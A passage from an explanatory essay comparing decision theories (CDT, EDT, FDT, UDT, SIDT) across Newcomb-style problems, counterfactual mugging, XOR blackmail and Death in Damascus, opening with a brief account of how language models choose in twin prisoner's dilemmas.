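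A model may also have no settled decision theory. Claude Haiku used both kinds of argument at the same level of similarity, and changing "similar" to "different" stopped it from cooperating. The results may not carry over to stronger models, because Kundu and colleagues mostly chose cheaper ones to limit costs. They cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to favour EDT.

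Such a trend would not show that EDT is correct. Models learn from human writing, which includes arguments for superrationality, and their developers train them further to behave in certain ways. Kundu and colleagues use their equilibrium to describe how models decide, and doubt that they can settle how an ideal agent should decide. A causal decision theorist could accept all their measurements and conclude that GPT-5.4 mini was the only model that consistently chose correctly in the prisoner's dilemma.

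## Criteria for judging what a theory recommends

Deciding whether an agent should cooperate with its twin requires a standard for judging choices, not just a count of how often it cooperates. Proponents of different theories tend to favour different standards. Most of these standards seem reasonable in the abstract, and they conflict only when an agent's surroundings contain copies of it or predictions about it.

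### Who ends up richer

The simplest standard is how much money a theory's followers make. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT and FDT agents get 10 each and CDT agents get 1. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. A one-boxer can therefore ask a two-boxer, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares add that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. It would be odd if parents had to keep the correct theory from their children.

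Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that the act itself earns nothing. The two-boxer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* complains that the predictor pays only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to acquire one. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains the reply as a dispute about whom to compare. Two-boxers do better among people who walk into a room containing only the thousand, and also among people who walk into a room containing the million as well. One-boxers are richer because they tend to walk into rooms with more money. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue in *Riches and Rationality* likewise calls the comparison unfair because the one-boxer had more money in front of her.

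This reply fails in the five-and-ten problem. Every agent can take either bill, so an agent that leaves with $5 had the same opportunities as one that leaves with $10. The reply does apply in the twin problem, but it is less convincing there because the defector's poor opportunities result from its own program running on another machine.

Evidential theorists cannot rely on the payoff argument everywhere either. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an EDT agent that sees both full takes both, because that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million-dollar box empty. Agents who would take only that box when both are full nearly always find the million in it.

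Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) argues that a predictor cannot penalize EDT in a single choice by rewarding whatever EDT calls irrational. Once the predictor convincingly announces which choice earns the reward, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it.

EDT can do worse on average than a rival theory when an agent makes several choices. Weatherson (2024) describes such a case in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* and says that for almost any two theories, there are some problems where each does better on average than the other. Isaacs and Levinstein give another case where EDT does worse. Kidnappers toss a coin in private and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless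 of the coin. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round, and he knows he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

If John refuses, a red light makes him 90% sure of torture. If he pays, red lights also become common after heads, so a red light is weaker evidence of torture. In a version where one round's light is bright and the other's is dim, his probability of torture if he pays is only about 86.7%. An EDT agent that fears torture enough therefore pays. But payers are tortured exactly as often as refusers, and they have less money. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

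### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only on fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and its payoff depends on what it does in that problem, not on how it decides. They argue that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure it runs but does have a say in what it does. Without the fairness requirement, someone could always rig a problem against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that enriches only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Their higher payoffs would not show that the theory is any good. Newcomb's predictor counts as fair because it pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

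The restriction helps sort some of the harder versions of the five-and-ten problem. The version in which the ten's payoff depends on what a proof system can prove is fair, because every program that takes the ten gets 10. Taking the five in that version therefore counts against Modal UDT. The probabilistic Troll Bridge looks unfair by the same test, since the troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing.

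Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they cannot yet define fairness formally. Suppose someone punishes every agent that acts as a certain FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on the action, yet FDT agents always lose and others may not. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare an FDT agent in this game with a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to find the matching game.

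Schwarz objects that the phrase "depends on what the agent does" is not neutral between theories. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. An evidential theorist can read "depends" as a matter of evidence, and on that reading EDT often beats FDT. On this view, FDT wins all the fair problems only if fairness is defined using FDT's idea of dependence.

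Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man is certain that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A CDT agent in his position declines and has a better life. A defender of FDT can answer that this comparison leaves out the men who were never born because their fathers reasoned their way to declining, so the two sides again disagree about whom to compare.

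Schwarz would compare theories across many decision problems without asking how the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents usually win on that measure. He admits that he cannot prove this measure is the better one. He also notes that a designer who wants cooperative agents could keep CDT and make the agents care about each other. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 20 if the other twin cooperates and 11 if it defects, while defecting is worth 11 and 2 in the same cases, so cooperating dominates. This is sensible engineering, but it changes what the agent wants, so it leaves open what a selfish agent should do.

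### Dominance

Causal theorists put more weight on dominance, the rule that one should never choose an act if another would do better however the rest of the world turns out. The rule can be applied without probabilities. It also matches the advice a selfish agent would get from a friend who could see the twin's move, since the friend would say to defect whichever move it was. The agent can predict this advice, so ignoring it seems perverse.

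Nobody applies the rule to every way of dividing up the possibilities, because it would then imply that students should not study. Causal theorists apply it only when the act does not cause the state. Evidential theorists also require that the act be no evidence about the state, and functional theorists require that the state not depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. The friend's advice shows the difficulty, because a friend who can see what an exact twin has done also knows what the agent will do, and is recommending a combination of choices that cannot occur.

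*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which a dominated act pays best. Death is a perfect predictor and has arranged to be wherever he expects a traveller to be tomorrow. The traveller values escaping at $1,000. Staying in Damascus or going to Aleppo is free. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but dying there includes a conversation with the gods, which the traveller values at $1,501.

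| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either alternative, so every standard version of CDT forbids it. But Death will be wherever the traveller is, so the only possible outcomes are worth 0, 0 and 500. EDT and FDT agents climb and get 500, while CDT agents die in one of the cities and get nothing. A causal theorist can still say that the climber would have gained another 500 by going elsewhere. That is the same claim as "the cooperating twin would have got 11", and people who reject one will probably reject the other.

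### Consistency over time

A theory is consistent over time if its followers do what they would earlier have wanted to commit themselves to doing. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. If it has not bound itself by the time of the examination, it later takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that recommends abandoning it is a poor candidate for the correct one. They also note that binding commitments take foresight and can take considerable resources, while an agent that acts as if it had made them needs neither. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept CDT's inconsistency as rational.

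EDT fails the test as well. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that knows the contents will take both boxes, and the predictor will have foreseen this. An EDT agent that doesn't know will take only the opaque box and probably find the million in it. An EDT agent will therefore pay the $1 to stay ignorant, though economists usually assume that free information cannot hurt a rational agent.

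The hardest case for most theories is counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $10. On heads, it gives the agent $1,000,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. (Nesov's sums were $100 and $10,000.) The coin has landed tails, the predictor has explained all this, and the offer will never recur. Should the agent pay?

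```
Before the toss:
    pay if asked:     0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10  =  499,995
    refuse if asked:                                       0

After seeing tails:
    pay:     −10
    refuse:    0
```

A UDT agent chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so it pays whether it decides before or after the toss. An FDT agent also pays. Seeing tails only tells it which output of its function to set, so its calculation still gives heads a weight of one half. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, but the coin does not.

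CDT and EDT agents that have seen tails refuse to pay, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also reports. They can no longer receive the million, so paying neither causes it nor is evidence for it. According to the wiki, if the predictor returned repeatedly, paying could raise the agent's chance of a later reward, and CDT too would then seem to recommend paying.

The verdict of SIDT depends on when the agent decides. An SIDT agent needs beliefs it could test, so suppose that the predictor makes its prediction before the toss and keeps it secret. If the agent decides before the toss, it reasons as follows:

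1. If I decide to pay when asked, the predictor has predicted this.
2. I then get 1,000,000 on heads and lose 10 on tails.
3. If I decide to refuse, the predictor has predicted that, and I get nothing either way.
4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so deciding to pay is worth 499,995.

It therefore decides to pay. If it decides after seeing tails, its beliefs still imply that the prediction matches its choice, but its payoff no longer depends on the prediction. Paying implies a loss of 10 and refusing implies no loss, so it refuses. Before the toss, an SIDT agent would regret the choice it will make after seeing tails.

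One objection to paying is that whether it is a good policy depends on which predictors exist. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a second predictor that rewards only agents who would refuse the first. If both predictors offer $1,000,000, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the second is below about one third. The right policy then depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and UDT's defenders accept this. They can reply that an agent with no particular reason to expect the second predictor should ignore it.

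Refusing looks worse if the predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents who always pay finish with $999,990 either way. Agents who look at the coin first and consider only what they would gain by paying at that point always refuse and get nothing.

However, consistency can require an agent to knowingly accept a certain loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, and who starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, provided that the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time. Schwarz considers this insane. He argues that a person who can avoid ruin by paying $1 should pay, and that it is irrelevant that a different sort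 of person would probably not have received the threat. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith is more sympathetic to following policies. He suspects that any attractive version of EDT has to follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to while "forgetting" some of what one knows. The most immediate objection is that such an agent sometimes knowingly takes the lower payoff, but Carlsmith does not find this decisive.

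### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail is a simpler version of Soares and Fallenstein's problem about a stock-trading agent and a scandal. (In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains this rule.

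| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **Agent that would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

As in the stock-trading version, an EDT agent compares only the two cells in which a letter arrives. It loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so it pays.

An SIDT agent reaches the same answer by considering what each choice implies. It believes that the letter is honest and that the predictor foresaw its choice. From these beliefs it infers "if I pay, there are no termites" and "if I refuse, there are termites", so paying implies the smaller loss.

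An FDT agent asks what would happen if its function returned "pay" or "refuse" on receiving a letter. The output affects when the predictor sends letters, but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, the rows of the table compare like this:

```
pay:     0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000  =  10,990 lost on average
refuse:  0.01 × 1,000,000                 =  10,000 lost on average
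```

In XOR blackmail, an FDT agent refuses to pay. *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts $1,000 from the payer's outcome even when no letter comes, which slightly widens the gap between paying and refusing but doesn't change the recommendation. A UDT agent compares the same two policies and also refuses. A CDT agent refuses too, because paying does not remove termites, but CDT and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent with termites refuses. According to FDT, if the agent had been going to pay, it would never have received the letter. According to CDT, it would have received the letter and paid, so the perfect predictor would have been wrong.

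Yudkowsky and Soares, Soares and Fallenstein, and Isaacs and Levinstein all think that paying is a mistake, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats the case as a decisive objection to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent pays even if it already expects to pay, and that anyone who can predict such an agent can keep extracting money by sending it good news.

Under the payoff standard, a defender of EDT can reply that, among agents who hold a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes agents who received no letter. This is the same dispute as the one about rooms, except that here the evidential theorist is the one who wants to compare only agents with the same observation. The reply is hard to sustain for anyone who uses long-run averages to argue for taking one box, because averages over everyone exposed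 to the rumour favour refusing.

### Suppositions that make sense

A theory should specify what follows from each option, including those the agent knows it will not take. Otherwise, nobody can check the theory's recommendations or implement them in a program. The five-and-ten problem tests this requirement because an agent certain of taking the five still has to evaluate taking the ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT fails here because an EDT agent that is certain it will perform an act must perform it. Schwarz answers that this requires two doubtful assumptions: that an act with probability zero has no defined value, and that any defined value counts as better than an undefined one. FDT fails differently, because it has no general method for supposing that a function returned a different output. SIDT's conditionals are always well defined, but once the agent knows its action, the conditionals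 about every other action are vacuously true.

CDT seems to do best. Schwarz denies that using it requires imagining anything impossible, because a person considering taking one box can imagine having a decision function that outputs "one box". But if the agent is a program with a twin, a causal theorist has to explain why the twin's function would have stayed the same if the agent's had been different.

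It may be too early to demand a complete account of what an FDT agent would suppose, since people on all sides can usually tell in the standard problems. But they may agree because those problems are simple, and a designer needs the theory most in cases where the answer isn't obvious to anyone.

### Stability under self-knowledge

It also seems reasonable to ask that an agent not change its mind merely because it has learned what it is about to do. CDT passes this test in the twin problem, where defecting looks better by 1 however sure the agent is of defecting. It fails in Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, Death is waiting in the city he predicted the traveller would choose, and the traveller's life is worth $1,000. A CDT agent that is 90% sure it will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it prefers to flee. But as it becomes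 surer that it will flee, staying begins to look better.

Joyce's solution has the agent adjust its beliefs until neither option looks better, which happens when it is 50.05% sure of staying. It may then do either. Arif Ahmed showed how this can go badly in a variant where both cities are free and a stranger offers a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so following it would give the traveller a real chance of escaping. Whatever the CDT agent expects to do, it values at least one city at 500 or more and the coin at only 499, so it declines the coin and dies. EDT and FDT agents buy it. Schwarz does not accept that CDT goes wrong here, so even this case does not settle the matter.

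Proof-based agents have the opposite problem. Knowing its own action can make such an agent's mistake permanent, and the chicken rule prevents this by keeping the agent from knowing what it will do. When judging theories for people, we can fairly exclude cases where the agent already knows its action, because people rarely have such knowledge and an agent that has it arguably has nothing left to decide. This exclusion is harder to justify for programs, which may be able to prove what they will do.

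### Small differences between agents

Exact copies are rare, so a theory's advice about them should also apply to near-copies. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent that matches one's choice 90% of the time, and an EDT agent cooperates in this case under the usual payoffs.

FDT has difficulty meeting this standard, because two approximations of the theory may count as different functions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that similar algorithms should vary together but acknowledges that no full theory of similarity exists. SIDT does worse, because if the twin's machine differs slightly, "if I cooperate, it cooperates" is no longer certain, and SIDT has no agreed rule for using an implication that is only probable. CDT fully meets the standard, since it recommends defecting at every degree of similarity.

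A theory can be too tolerant about what it counts as similar reasoning. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and most others take one. For an agent that does not know its own eye colour, taking one box would be evidence that the opaque box is full, so EDT would recommend it. FDT recommends taking both, because the agent's eye colour does not depend on its decision. A theory therefore needs to allow for degrees of similarity in reasoning without counting every correlation as similar reasoning.

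### The verdicts side by side

Each verdict below holds only under the stated assumption. Unless the table says otherwise, the agent in counterfactual mugging has already seen tails, and the agent in XOR blackmail has already received the letter.

| Theory | Five-and-ten | Twin problem | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Takes the ten, if it sets aside proofs about its own act | Defects, if its graph treats the twin's choice as physically separate | Refuses, if it can no longer influence the prediction | Refuses, if paying has no effect on termites |
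| **EDT** | Takes the ten, if both acts have positive probability | Cooperates, if the chance of a match is above 0.55 | Refuses, if it updates on the coin | Pays, if it updates on the letter and both acts have positive probability |
| **FDT** | Takes the ten, if its graph keeps the link from output to payoff | Cooperates, if both twins compute the same function | Pays, if its graph links the prediction to its output | Refuses, if its graph does not link termites to its output |
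| **UDT** | Takes the ten, if something such as the chicken rule blocks spurious proofs | Cooperates, if it can work out that the outputs match | Pays, if its starting beliefs give each side of the coin equal weight | Refuses, if termites are independent of its policy |
| **SIDT** | Takes the ten, if it does not know its action beforehand or uses the chicken rule | Cooperates, if both machines start in the same state and receive the same inputs | Refuses; pays if it decides before the toss | Pays, if it is certain that the letter is honest and the prediction correct |
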